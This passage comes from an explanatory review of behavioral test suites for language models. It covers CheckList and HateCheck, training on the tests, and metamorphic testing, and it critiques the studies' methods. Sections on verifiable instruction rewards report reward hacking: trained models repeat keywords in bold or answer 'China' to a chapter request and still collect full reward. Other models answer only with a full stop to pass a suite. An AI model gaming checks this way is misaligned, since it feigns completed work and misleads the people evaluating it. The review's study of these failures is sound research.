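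Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. The researchers used coverage to choose 6,541 extra training examples for a film-review model, which raised its accuracy from 90.22% to 90.41%. Choosing the same number at random raised it to 90.45%. For duplicate questions, coverage did slightly better than random choice (91.03% against 90.96%).

### Pass rates and performance in use

A high pass rate would be more useful to a buyer if it predicted fewer errors once the system is in use. The CheckList and HateCheck studies don't test whether it does. Microsoft's team found previously unknown bugs in a service that customers were already using, but Ribeiro and colleagues don't report how often customers ran into them.

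Zhou and colleagues come somewhat closer by recording accuracy on different test sets at many points during training and checking whether the scores rose and fell together. Scores on the standard benchmarks had correlations above 0.95 with each other but low correlations with scores on many of the specialized test sets. A suite can therefore measure something that a benchmark misses. The comparison doesn't show whether the suite or the benchmark better predicts performance in use.

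A moderation site could check this by running several detectors on both HateCheck and a random sample of its recent posts, labeled by people, and comparing how the two sets of results rank the detectors. The sample would need to be large. If 1% of posts are hateful, 10,000 posts contain only about 100 hateful ones, and perhaps a handful of negated statements or counter-speech.

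## Training a model on the tests

A developer whose detector flags sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die" as hateful could train it on more examples of negated hate, as Röttger and colleagues suggest. The pass rate would probably rise, but that wouldn't show whether the model had learned how negation works or only that sentences of the form "No ... deserves to die" are harmless.

Luz de Araujo and Roth call this a dilemma. A developer who ignores a failed test wastes what it revealed, but training on similar cases may produce a model that passes the suite and is no better at anything else. AdaTest's users deal with this by looking for new failures after each round of training. A published suite has a fixed set of cases, so the developer has to decide which ones to keep out of training.

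### Inoculation by fine-tuning

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, trained models on challenge sets to find out why the models had failed them. They took a model that did well on ordinary held-out data and badly on a challenge set, fine-tuned it on a small number of challenge examples, and tested it again on both. They interpret the results as follows:

| Score on the challenge set | Score on ordinary data | Interpretation |
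|---|---|---|
| Rises to about the ordinary score | Stays the same | The original training data lacked variety |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The model itself has a weakness |
| Rises or stays the same | Falls | The two datasets conflict, for example in how often each label occurs |

Their main experiments used two pre-BERT models that predict whether one sentence follows from another. One challenge set added "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair, because the models tended to treat any negation word as a sign of contradiction. After fine-tuning on only 100 examples, one model closed more than 90% of the gap between its challenge score and its ordinary score, with little loss on ordinary data. Fine-tuning on misspelled sentences hardly helped either model.

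The quick recovery is good evidence that the original failure came from a gap in the training data. It doesn't show that the model now understands negation, because every unseen test example ended with the same five words, and the model could have learned to ignore them.

Such a recovery can be misleading. On a set of number problems, the same model closed the whole gap after training on 100 examples, which is too few to learn arithmetic from. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules correctly labeled more than 80% of the set. For instance, 35% of the examples had "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those were labeled "neutral". The model's accuracy on ordinary data also fell substantially.

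*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) reports the same trade-off for statements about tables. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on 100 to 300 altered examples improved its results on other altered examples but worsened them on the original test sets.

Splitting a suite at random into training and test cases doesn't solve the problem. Many HateCheck templates produce seven cases, one for each group. If half of all cases go into training, then for any test case from one of these templates, there is a 98% chance (1 − 0.5⁶) that the model trained on at least one of the other six. The model can then pass by recognizing a sentence it has already seen with a different group's name.

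### Holding out parts of HateCheck

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HATECHECK*, therefore kept whole parts of the suite out of training. They first fine-tuned BERT on one of the two tweet collections that Röttger and colleagues had used, then on about half of the remaining HateCheck cases. They repeated this until each part had been left out once:

| Left out of training | Number of splits | Change in accuracy on the part left out |
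|---|---|---|
| One identity group | 7 | Large improvement |
| One functionality | 29 | Smaller improvement |
| One capability | 11 | No significant change |

The improvement for unseen groups is the least surprising, since the model had trained on the same templates with other names. The improvement for unseen functionalities depended on training on related ones. A model that had never trained on negated hate could still train on negated praise, such as "[group] lives do not matter". When the researchers held out every test of a capability, such as both negation tests, the benefit disappeared.

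They also tried a random split, and trained one model on HateCheck without any tweets. This model did about as well on the random split's test cases as the models trained on tweets first, but far worse on real tweets. A developer who looked only at the random split would have had no reason to prefer the other models.

Training on HateCheck also made the models significantly worse at classifying ordinary tweets. One tweet, a plea for a scholarship, was written with a space between every letter. The model's estimated probability that the tweet was harmless fell from 98.5% to 1.4%. HateCheck includes this spacing only in hateful cases, so the model had probably learned to treat it as a sign of hate.

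Some changes were improvements. The model's probability that a tweet abusing men was hateful rose from 21% to 98%, even though HateCheck doesn't cover abuse of men. The researchers picked both tweets from those with the largest changes, so these examples don't show how often such changes happen.

### How BELUGA trains on each type of test

In 2023, Luz de Araujo and Roth extended this approach to CheckList's three suites with a method they call BELUGA. It needs a training loss for each type of test, because only minimum functionality tests come with a label for every input:

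`MFT loss = −log(probability of the correct label)`

`INV loss = −Σ ŷ₀[k] · log ŷᵢ[k], summed over the labels k`

`DIR loss = −log(1 − ε)`

The first loss is the ordinary one for training a classifier. The second compares the model's predictions for an original text and an edited version. If the model gives the original a 0.9 probability of being positive and the edited version 0.6, the second loss is 0.55. If it gives both 0.9, the loss is 0.33. The loss is zero only when the model gives both texts the same label with complete certainty, whether or not that label is right.

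In the third formula, ε is how far a prediction moved in the wrong direction. If confidence should not rise but goes from 0.70 to 0.85, ε is 0.15 and the loss is 0.16. If confidence stays level or falls, the loss is zero. The sentiment model was so confident that these losses were close to zero from the start, so it could learn little from the directional tests.

For duplicate questions, where the directional tests expect a particular label, BELUGA uses the first formula instead.

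### Four training set-ups and one score

The researchers compared four ways of training a model: on ordinary data only, on ordinary data followed by the suite, on a mixture of the two, and on ordinary data followed by the mixture. They scored each model on suite cases from functionalities it had trained on. They then retrained it, leaving out one functionality, capability or test type at a time, and scored it on the cases left out.

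They combine the average pass rate *s* with the score on ordinary held-out data *d*, using the harmonic mean:

`G = 2 · s · d / (s + d)`

A high value of *s* or *d* can't make up for a very low value of the other in *G*. If *s* is 90 and *d* is 10, their ordinary average is 50, but *G* is 18.

These are the results for models trained in the usual way, without any of the extra methods described below. The first two columns give accuracy on film reviews and exact match on SQuAD, the share of answers that match a reference answer exactly. The other columns give *G* for sentiment:

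| Training data | Film reviews | SQuAD | *G*, all tests seen | *G*, new functionality | *G*, new capability | *G*, new test type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 91.74 | 84.58 | 72.94 | 72.94 | 72.94 | 72.94 |
| Ordinary, then suite | 82.34 | 3.82 | 90.31 | 86.58 | 80.95 | 65.98 |
| Mixture | 91.28 | 85.45 | 94.15 | 90.97 | 80.07 | 71.81 |
| Ordinary, then mixture | 90.83 | 83.41 | 93.92 | 90.04 | 80.35 | 71.93 |

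For sentiment, training on the suite helped with functionalities and capabilities that the model hadn't seen. But *G* for the mixture was 94 when measured on seen functionalities, 80 on a new capability, and slightly below the starting point on a new type of test. Testing only on seen functionalities would therefore have overstated how well the training generalized.

The researchers also tried seven methods meant to help models generalize, such as heavier penalties on large weights. With ordinary fine-tuning, this made 24 combinations of method and set-up that used the suite. The averages over all 24 show the same decline from left to right in every task:

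| Task | *G* without the suite | New functionality | New capability | New test type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.94 | 85.97 | 78.15 | 69.54 |
| Duplicate questions | 74.70 | 75.04 | 72.22 | 71.55 |
| Reading comprehension | 67.58 | 49.23 | 46.66 | 43.46 |

Training on the tests clearly helps only with sentiment, and part of that gain may come from learning the suite's airline vocabulary and neutral label, which the film reviews lack. The reading averages are low mainly because several models failed almost completely on ordinary questions.

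### The reading model that answered with a full stop

The reading model was first trained on SQuAD. Further training on the suite alone reduced its exact match on SQuAD from 84.58 to 3.82, while its average pass rate on the suite, calculated from *G*, rose from about 56% to about 90%.

Luz de Araujo and Roth found that some of the failed models answered with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing. The models did this on ordinary SQuAD questions and on invariance tests, but answered the minimum functionality tests almost perfectly.

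A model could do both because of what the suite contains. All the minimum functionality tests use short template passages, such as "Maria is an intern. Austin is an editor." The invariance tests use real SQuAD passages but require only that the answer stay the same after an edit. So during this second stage of training, the model never saw a correct answer to a question about a real passage. Answering every such question with a full stop satisfied the invariance tests.

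The problem affected five of the eight methods in this set-up, while the other three kept exact match above 83. The researchers chose the number of training rounds and similar settings based on performance on a separate part of the suite. That check couldn't detect the collapse, because the failed models passed the suite.

### A different constant answer for each subject

The sentiment model failed in a similar way when the researchers left out the minimum functionality tests. They trained it on film reviews and then only on invariance and directional tests, all of which a model can pass by always giving the same answer. It then labeled 95.18% of the film reviews in the test set negative, although only 47.25% were, so its accuracy on them was at most about 52%.

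On the minimum functionality tests, the model did the opposite, labeling only 0.29% of the examples negative when the correct share was 43.42%. Each invariance test compares a text only with an edited version of itself, so the model could use one constant answer for film reviews and another for the suite without affecting the loss.

The duplicate-question model didn't collapse into giving every pair the same answer when it trained without minimum functionality tests. It labeled 58.70% of ordinary pairs "not duplicates", close to the correct share of 63.25%. A constant answer would have failed many of its directional tests.

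### Similar templates with opposite labels

A model can sometimes do worse on a functionality after training on a closely related one. CheckList's tests of symmetric and asymmetric relations use almost the same template:

| First question | Second question | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Is Natalie dating Sophia? | Is Sophia dating Natalie? | Duplicates |
| Is Matthew lying to Nicole? | Is Nicole lying to Matthew? | Not duplicates |

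Suppose researchers train the model on the dating questions and hold out the lying questions. In every training pair of this form, the names are swapped and the answer is "duplicates". The easiest rule to learn is that swapped names mean duplicates, and this rule gets every held-out pair wrong. If the researchers instead hold out the whole capability, the model trains on neither test and can't learn this rule from them, so it can do better on the lying questions despite having seen fewer related examples.

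Training on both tests forces the model to take account of the verb, at least for the verbs in the word lists. A developer who trains on cases from a test suite should therefore include the contrasting cases too, although HateCheck's spelling tests have none.

### Mixing ordinary data back in

Including ordinary examples in the second stage prevented the worst failures. The average score on ordinary data across the three tasks and all eight methods was 67.5 after training on the suite alone and 88.0 after training on both the suite and ordinary examples, compared with 89.2 for models that never trained on the suite. A model that answers everything with a full stop incurs a large loss when the training data includes real questions and their correct answers.

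Using the mixture doesn't make the training generalize to new capabilities. A model trained with the usual method on ordinary data and then on the mixture had a reading score of 63.54 on new capabilities, down from 67.58. No combination of method and set-up significantly improved that score. Luz de Araujo and Roth conclude that developers shouldn't train on behavioral tests with current methods. That seems right for a suite the developer also wants to use as a test. Developers who train on a suite anyway should leave whole capabilities out of the training, then check the model on those and on ordinary data.

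### Putting the rules in the prompt

Researchers can also tell a large language model what the tests expect. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) tested this approach in *Functionality learning through specification instructions*. One of the researchers wrote 144 rules covering the CheckList suites and HateCheck. One rule, for example, says that typos in a question don't affect its answer. They then added the rules for each task to the prompts of seven models.

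The smaller models got worse on average. ChatGPT's average *G*, with a few worked examples in the prompt, rose from 59.62 to 60.91, although it fell on sentiment. The gap between seen and unseen functionalities was much smaller than after fine-tuning, partly because individual rules made little difference. Removing the one rule that applied to a test case lowered ChatGPT's score on duplicate questions from 80.13 to 78.01 and slightly raised its reading score. Prompting avoids most of the overfitting but is a weak way to correct a particular failure.

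### Rewarding instructions that a program can check

The same dilemma has returned on a larger scale in chatbot training. IFEval, a popular benchmark, takes ordinary requests and adds instructions from 25 templates, such as a minimum word count or a keyword to include. A short program checks whether the answer complies. Developers can use the same program to assign rewards in reinforcement learning, where the model writes many answers and training makes those with high rewards more likely.

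Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, found that many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval but below 50% on IFBench, their new benchmark with 58 other kinds of instruction. They then trained a version of Tülu 3, an open model, on IFEval's templates and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench. The last column gives its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the quality of whole answers:

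| Reward in training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Compliance only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Compliance, adjusted for general quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The improvement on IFBench shows that the model learned more than the training templates. But the answers got worse in other ways. One overtrained model, asked what price would maximize a flower shop's profit and told to include several keywords, just repeated the keywords in bold. Adjusting the reward to account for general quality, as judged by another model, avoided most of the decline on AlpacaEval but also removed most of the gain on IFBench.

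Even within one template, the range of values used in training mattered. In one comparison, the researchers trained a model on limits such as 20 to 40 sentences and tested it on limits of 1 to 20. It consistently scored lower on IFEval than models whose training had included the tested range.

Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, trained a Qwen model on the 29 new templates, and the median length of its answers fell from 114 words to 18. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternative history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times. The model answered "China" and received the full reward, because the checking program checked only the limit on repetition. This is the same kind of failure as the reading model's full stop.

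Goldstein and colleagues also built training tasks whose reward depends on the answer's content. After training on these tasks, answers stayed long, and scores on two outside benchmarks rose by 0.9 and 0.3 points, compared with falls of 1.8 and 0.8 after training on the 29 templates. These differences are small, and the two sets of tasks covered different subjects. The language model that checks content is also fairly lenient. It accepted 45 of 78 answers that people had rejected, so a model could still learn to pass this check without doing the task.

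The decline in quality appears in several models. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) rewarded compliance in five set-ups using three small models. Average compliance on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%, while the quality of the answers, which GPT-5.6 Sol rated from 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. They also compared three pairs of released OLMo 3 models, from before and after reinforcement learning that included such rewards among others. In each pair, the later model complied more often and gave worse answers.

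Their remedy, CALIF, uses the original model to estimate whether an answer still fits the request. Before training, that model answers each prompt twice, once with the added instruction and once without it. The researchers then calculate how probable the original model finds each answer when it is given only the request. These two values set a range:

| Probability of a new answer, given only the request | Reward |
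|---|---|
| Below the range | Compliance only |
| Within the range | Compliance plus 0.1, if the answer meets at least one instruction |
| Above the range | None |

The upper limit is necessary because a model rewarded only for probable answers starts to repeat phrases, since repeated text is easy to predict. With CALIF, average quality was 4.59, about the same as before training. Compliance rose to 34.64%, but this increase was less than half the increase from rewarding compliance alone.

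## Whether the tests still find failures in large language models

The models in CheckList's published tables date from 2019 or early 2020, so its failure rates don't show whether current language models still fail the same cases. New cases of the same three types might expose failures even if the old ones no longer do. Finding a failure doesn't establish how much it matters to people who use the model.

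### The original suites

There is little evidence on how chatbots perform on the published test suites. Luz de Araujo and Roth ran ChatGPT on all three suites in 2023, but their main score combines the pass rate with ordinary accuracy. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 apply this kind of testing to language models, but they all use new test cases. None of them gives a CheckList score for a frontier model released in 2026.

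A high score would also be ambiguous, because the model could have either learned the tested functionalities or memorized the test cases. Ribeiro and colleagues published the suites in 2020, so a model that learned from web text may have trained on the cases and their labels. A tester can check for this by writing new cases for the same functionalities. If a model passes 98% of the published negation cases and 97% of the new ones, memorization is an unlikely explanation. If it passes only 80% of the new ones, either it memorized some of the published cases or the new ones are harder. The new cases need new sentence patterns, because a model that has memorized a template may also handle new words in its slots.

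The released cases for CheckList's test of asymmetric relations are wrongly labeled "duplicates", which provides another way to check for memorization. A model that gets similar new pairs right but calls the published ones duplicates has probably memorized the file.

### CheckList's capabilities with new edits

*Test It Before You Trust It* gives results by capability for two more recent models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers took 50 chat messages and 50 yes-or-no questions and edited nearly all of them by hand, using a script only for typos. They then checked whether the answers changed as expected. These are the pass rates when the prompt contained no worked examples and each question came with background information:

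| Capability | Sentiment, GPT-4o | Sentiment, Gemini | Questions, GPT-4o | Questions, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy (synonyms) | 84% | 84% | 94% | 92% |
| Vocabulary | 88% | 84% | 94% | 92% |
| Robustness (typos) | 84% | 86% | 94% | 92% |
| Fairness | 86% | 90% | 90% | 86% |
| Negation | 88% | 78% | 84% | 64% |
| Temporal | 84% | 74% | not tested | not tested |
| Named entities | 86% | 90% | not tested | not tested |
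| Coreference | not tested | not tested | 98% | 96% |
| Semantic role labeling | not tested | not tested | 96% | 92% |

Some of the failures are convincing. Gemini answered that the US Military Academy would reject an applicant with multiple sclerosis, but gave the opposite answer when the question contained the misspelling "scleorsis". GPT-4o answered that an anchovy born in 2020 could not survive until the 25th US census, but changed its answer when the question began "Considering an anchovy born in 2020, can it".

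The negation results are less reliable. One edit changes "common" to "not uncommon" in a question about finding a penguin in Miami. The paper's formal rule expects the opposite answer, but the two phrases mean nearly the same thing, so a model that reads the question correctly would fail. If many of the edits are like this one, Gemini's 64% may partly reflect wrong expected answers.

One of the fairness examples has a similar problem. GPT-4o changed its answer to a question about seating every Chief Justice of the United States on a Boeing 737 when "Chief Justice" became "female Chief Justice". The country has never had a female Chief Justice, so the edit changes the facts as well as the gender. In another example, the sentiment label changed from negative to neutral when "The traffic is heavy" became "She thinks the traffic is heavy". The paper suggests gender stereotyping, but "She thinks"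 also turns a statement into a report of someone's opinion. A tester would need to compare it with "He thinks the traffic is heavy".

Most differences between the two models are too small to interpret, because each message or question accounts for two percentage points and the paper reports no false-alarm rate.

### Comparing an edit with no edit

A chatbot may answer the same prompt differently the second time, and *Test It Before You Trust It* appears to contain an example. With the same prompt, GPT-4o labeled between 45 and 47 of the 50 unedited messages correctly, depending on which edit the researchers were testing. They probably sent the unedited messages again for each kind of edit and got different answers to at least two of them.

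An invariance test needs exact repeats as a control because a model may label the same text differently from one run to the next. Suppose a tester sends each of 1,000 texts three times, twice unchanged and once with a typo. The label differs between the original and the edited version for 60 texts (6%), and between the two unchanged copies for 40 (4%). The typo seems to have added about 2 percentage points, so reporting a 6% failure rate would make its effect look three times as large.

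The 2-point difference is uncertain. If the two rates came from separate samples of 1,000 texts each, the 95% margin of error would be about 1.9 points. With 100 texts each, it would be about 6 points, too large to tell whether typos had any effect. Using the same texts for both rates usually narrows the margin.

Subtracting one rate from the other can also miss a real effect. Let *p* be the probability that the model calls the original text positive and *q* the probability that it calls the edited text positive, with only two labels available:

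`change with no edit = 2p(1 − p)`

`change after the edit = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)`

If *p* is 0.5, both formulas give 50% whatever the value of *q*. The difference between the rates would then be zero even if an edit made the model label the text positive every time. When practical, testers can avoid this problem by running each version ten times and comparing how often each label appears.

### The largest metamorphic study

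In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 papers. They ran 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, using public datasets for four tasks. This produced about 560,000 test cases, and the average failure rate was 18%.

One of the 36 relations makes no change to the input. It can serve as a control, although the paper doesn't use it that way:

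| Edit | Expected output | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Same | 10% |
| Change capital letters | Same | 10% |
| Add spaces | Same | 12% |
| Insert a word | Same | 17% |
| Paraphrase | Same | 17% |
| Replace words with synonyms | Same | 19% |
| Make keyboard typos | Same | 21% |
| Replace characters at random | Same | 23% |
| Add a negation | Different | 27% |

Capitalization apparently had no effect on average, and added spaces had little. Typos and random characters clearly had larger effects. The comparison is rough, because most rows have a different mix of tasks from the control. Word insertion has nearly the same mix as the control, and its rate was 7 points higher.

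Cho and colleagues conclude that randomness isn't a major concern. They reran the 99,099 failed cases nine times and found that 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs. But they didn't rerun the cases that passed, and a case may fail repeatedly because the test is wrong. Among false alarms caused by a faulty edit, 46% failed all ten times, compared with 21% of confirmed failures.

The researchers also checked a sample of failures by hand and judged 62% of them to be real. (The paper gives the sample size as 967 in one place and 937 in another.) They sampled equally from each combination of model, task and relation, so 62% isn't the share of all failures that were real. The most common cause of false alarms was an edit that changed too much or too little. In one misspelling test, "capital" became "apitpul". Other false alarms came from the rule for comparing free text, which often counted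 two ways of saying that the answer is unknown as different answers. *LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026), which describes the software, reports false-alarm rates from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and task.

The highest failure rate, 80%, came from a test that swaps two entities in a one-way relation, such as parent and child, and expects the opposite relation. Cho and colleagues list this test among those with few false alarms. It resembles CheckList's 2020 questions about who is hurting whom. But in this task, the models' answers to the unedited questions matched the dataset's label only about 13% of the time, partly because several answers can be correct. The high failure rate may therefore be due more to a poorly defined task than to how the models handle word order.

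Consistency checks also missed most of the wrong answers. On average, the model's answer to the original input disagreed with the dataset's label in about 37% of cases, and 27% of all cases had such a wrong answer but still passed the metamorphic test. In another 11%, the original answer was right but the test failed. These failures are the best argument for testing edited inputs even when labels are available.

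### Surface edits, conflicting instructions and impossible questions

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) uses edited versions of 100 school math problems from a public collection. A language model generated 5,673 candidate cases, and automatic checks accepted 4,473 of them. Six kinds of edit should leave the answer unchanged. A seventh makes the problem unanswerable, so the tested model should refuse or point out what is wrong.

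Every problem has a known numerical answer, so the suite combines invariance with a minimum functionality test. A model can't pass by repeating the same wrong number. In the table, the first row gives accuracy on the unedited problems, averaged over three runs. The other rows weight each case by how much of the text changed:

| Edit | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
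| None | 98.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 72.3% |
| Paraphrase | 96.5% | 91.7% | 86.7% | 68.5% |
| Typos and other noise | 98.9% | 93.5% | 85.3% | 47.2% |
| Formatting | 98.5% | 94.6% | 81.2% | 73.2% |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6% | 94.7% | 68.3% | 72.9% |
| Unneeded background | 99.0% | 93.4% | 64.8% | 77.6% |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1% | 74.0% | 69.2% | 56.1% |
| Unanswerable problem | 69.5% | 66.2% | 70.9% | 76.8% |

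The first five kinds of edit made little difference for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Noise caused a large drop only for Phi-4-mini, a small open model, and extra text caused a large drop only for GPT-4o mini. Typo tests can therefore still be useful to developers who run small models on their own servers, even if the strongest models pass them. Memorization may explain part of the high baseline, because the problems have been public since 2021.

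The conflicting instructions range from a mild suggestion to a line beginning "Administrator:". Accuracy for o4-mini and Gemini fell below 80% of their baseline only at the most explicit level, while GPT-4o mini's did so at the second level, a hint to use the wrong operation. The expected output is debatable because the contradictory line is in the same message as the problem, and a user who writes "ignore the above" may want the model to do so. A test that put the line inside a quoted document would be more convincing.

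When an unanswerable problem lacked necessary information, all four models recognized this at least 92% of the time. When the problem had an impossible premise, three of the models succeeded only 7% to 8% of the time, and they usually did the arithmetic and gave a number. Phi-4-mini, the weakest of the four at ordinary math, succeeded 47% of the time.

Golsefid reports no human check of the test cases or the scores. GPT-4o mini scored the responses to unanswerable problems, including its own.

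### Failures caused by the prompt or the scoring program

The prompt may have caused some of the impossible-premise failures, because it told every model to return a final numerical answer, which discourages objecting to the question. It can't explain all of them, because the models often declined to answer when information was missing. Repeating the test with "or say that the problem has no answer" added to the prompt would show how much the wording matters.

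Seemingly harmless changes to a prompt can have large effects. Golsefid cites a 2024 study in which formatting alone changed accuracy by as much as 76 points on one task. In *Test It Before You Trust It*, adding a few worked examples raised Gemini's pass rate on the temporal sentiment tests from 74% to 88%. A tester should therefore keep the instructions fixed while editing the input text, then repeat the comparison with other instructions.

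The program that extracts the answer can also create failures. Golsefid's program looks for an answer in one of two set formats and otherwise takes the last number in the response. If the right answer is 18 and the model writes "She pays $18 for the 3 tickets", the program records 3. If an edit changes the style of the response, the result could therefore look like an arithmetic error. Testers can catch this by reading a sample of the failures and separately counting responses that the program can't read.

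In one example from Cho and colleagues, the right answer depends on the instructions. The passage says that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question asks what features glaciers form. GPT-4o answered "unknown", but answered "cirque" after the software added spaces. Cho and colleagues say "unknown" is correct because a cirque forms glaciers and not the reverse. Glaciers do carve cirques, so "unknown" is correct only because the prompt told the model to use nothing but the passage. The example also doesn't show whether the spaces changed the answer, since the model might have changed it anyway if given the same prompt again.

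### Whether larger or newer models do better

In the 2025 study by Cho and colleagues, GPT-4 had the lowest failure rate (14%), followed by Llama 3.1 (18%) and Hermes 2 (21%). By contrast, *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger models within a family are less stable.

They gave seven open models 19 science, math and economics problems, each in eight versions. Another model compared each response with a reference solution and gave a similarity score. A response counted as stable if its score moved by less than 0.05:

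| Family | Size | Stable responses | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 | 70B | 50.7% | 0.086 |
| Hermes 4 | 405B | 67.1% | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 | 30B | 79.6% | 0.049 |
| Qwen3 | 235B | 69.7% | 0.072 |
| gpt-oss | 20B | 27.0% | 0.211 |
| gpt-oss | 120B | 64.5% | 0.143 |

Only the Qwen3 results clearly support the claim. The larger gpt-oss model was much more stable on both measures, and the two measures give conflicting results for Hermes.

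The design has other weaknesses. The researchers sampled only one response per prompt, at a setting that makes responses vary. One of the eight versions was the unedited problem, which could have served as the control. The stability rates seem to include it instead, since the percentages match counts out of 152 (19 × 8). A limit of 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words) may also have cut off responses from models that write long solutions.

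Only one edit, adding a contrast with another scenario, lowered every model's average score. De Zarzà and colleagues acknowledge that this edit doesn't strictly preserve the meaning. It could also lower the similarity score without making the answer wrong, because an answer that discusses the added scenario is less like the reference.

Together, these studies suggest that stronger models handle typos, paraphrases and irrelevant text better, but are not necessarily better at handling impossible questions. The newest models they tested date from 2025. There is some evidence on later models. LEST's reviewers confirmed 19 failures by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and the models that Wang and Song tested on HateCheck in 2026 still misjudged some quoted hate speech.

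### Negation in small decision models

Simple negation remains difficult for some small models built for automated decisions. In *JevBench*, Feng (2026) tested 21 open models that answer questions such as whether a customer wants a refund by giving a probability for each possible answer. The largest has 9.7 billion parameters, so the results don't describe frontier chatbots.

Feng sent identical requests three times and got identical answers from every model. Random variation therefore can't explain a change after an edit. One test asks a yes-or-no question and its negation, and checks that the two probabilities of "yes" add up to 1:

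`|p(yes) + p(yes to the negated question) − 1| ≤ 0.05`

The models passed only 7% of the time on average when questions were negated with templates, such as one asking whether it is false that the original question's answer is yes. They passed 42% of the time when the negations had more natural wording. Some failures were only small errors in probability, but in 87% of the failed template cases, the model contradicted itself by favoring "yes" to both the original question and its negation, or "no" to both. Such contradictions occurred in about 81% of all template cases and about 30% of all cases with natural wording.

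People rarely write questions like the template, but software that automatically reverses a condition might produce them. The benchmark's overall score is harder to use, because a program that ignores the text and gives every answer the same probability scores 89.4, while the best real model scores 83.9. Feng therefore reports accuracy as well.

### What the failures mean for users

None of these studies measured how often such failures harm anyone. A failure's importance depends partly on how often users write the kind of text that causes it. Suppose a company labels a million messages, 5% of which contain a typo, and typos change the label 2 percentage points more often than rerunning the same text does. Typos would then change about 1,000 labels. If the company's baseline for the typo test shows that the model also changes its label on 4% of exact repeats, rerunning the whole batch would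 change about 40,000. The company should address the variation between runs first.

Some rarer failures matter more because of the decisions that depend on the answer. Misspelling the name of a disease could change a decision about an applicant. In *JevBench*, two models often changed an answer when the other questions in the same request were reordered. A company using either model could send the same customer message to different teams just because the questions were in a different order.

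### Simple templates as regression tests

The strongest models may pass nearly every simple case, and the few remaining failures may mostly be errors in the tests. If so, conflicting instructions or impossible questions seem more likely to reveal new weaknesses in a frontier model than another thousand sentences like "I didn't love the food." This doesn't seem true of small models like those in *JevBench*.

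Simple templates are still useful for regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after a change to check that nothing has broken. The change might be to the model, the prompt or the program that reads the answers. Rerunning existing cases takes little work, and if the old version passed them all, any new failure stands out. Keeping the suite private also reduces the risk that the next model has trained on it.

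Cho and colleagues propose running their software automatically after each change and checking whether the failure rate has risen significantly. But some cases can start failing without raising the overall rate. Suppose the old and new versions each fail 20 of 1,000 cases, but only five cases fail in both. The rate is still 2%, but 15 cases that used to pass now fail, so developers should compare the versions case by case.

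That comparison also needs repeated runs. If a case fails 30% of the time in both versions and each version runs it once, there is a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) that the old version passes and the new one fails. Rerunning such cases several times on both versions would keep a developer from blocking a release over a chance difference.

Regression testing also helps developers find the cause of a failure. In ordinary software, a failed test can lead an engineer to a specific piece of code, as *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) points out, but a language model's error may come from billions of parameters and training data that the tester has never seen. A developer who changed only the prompt between two runs at least knows to check the prompt first.
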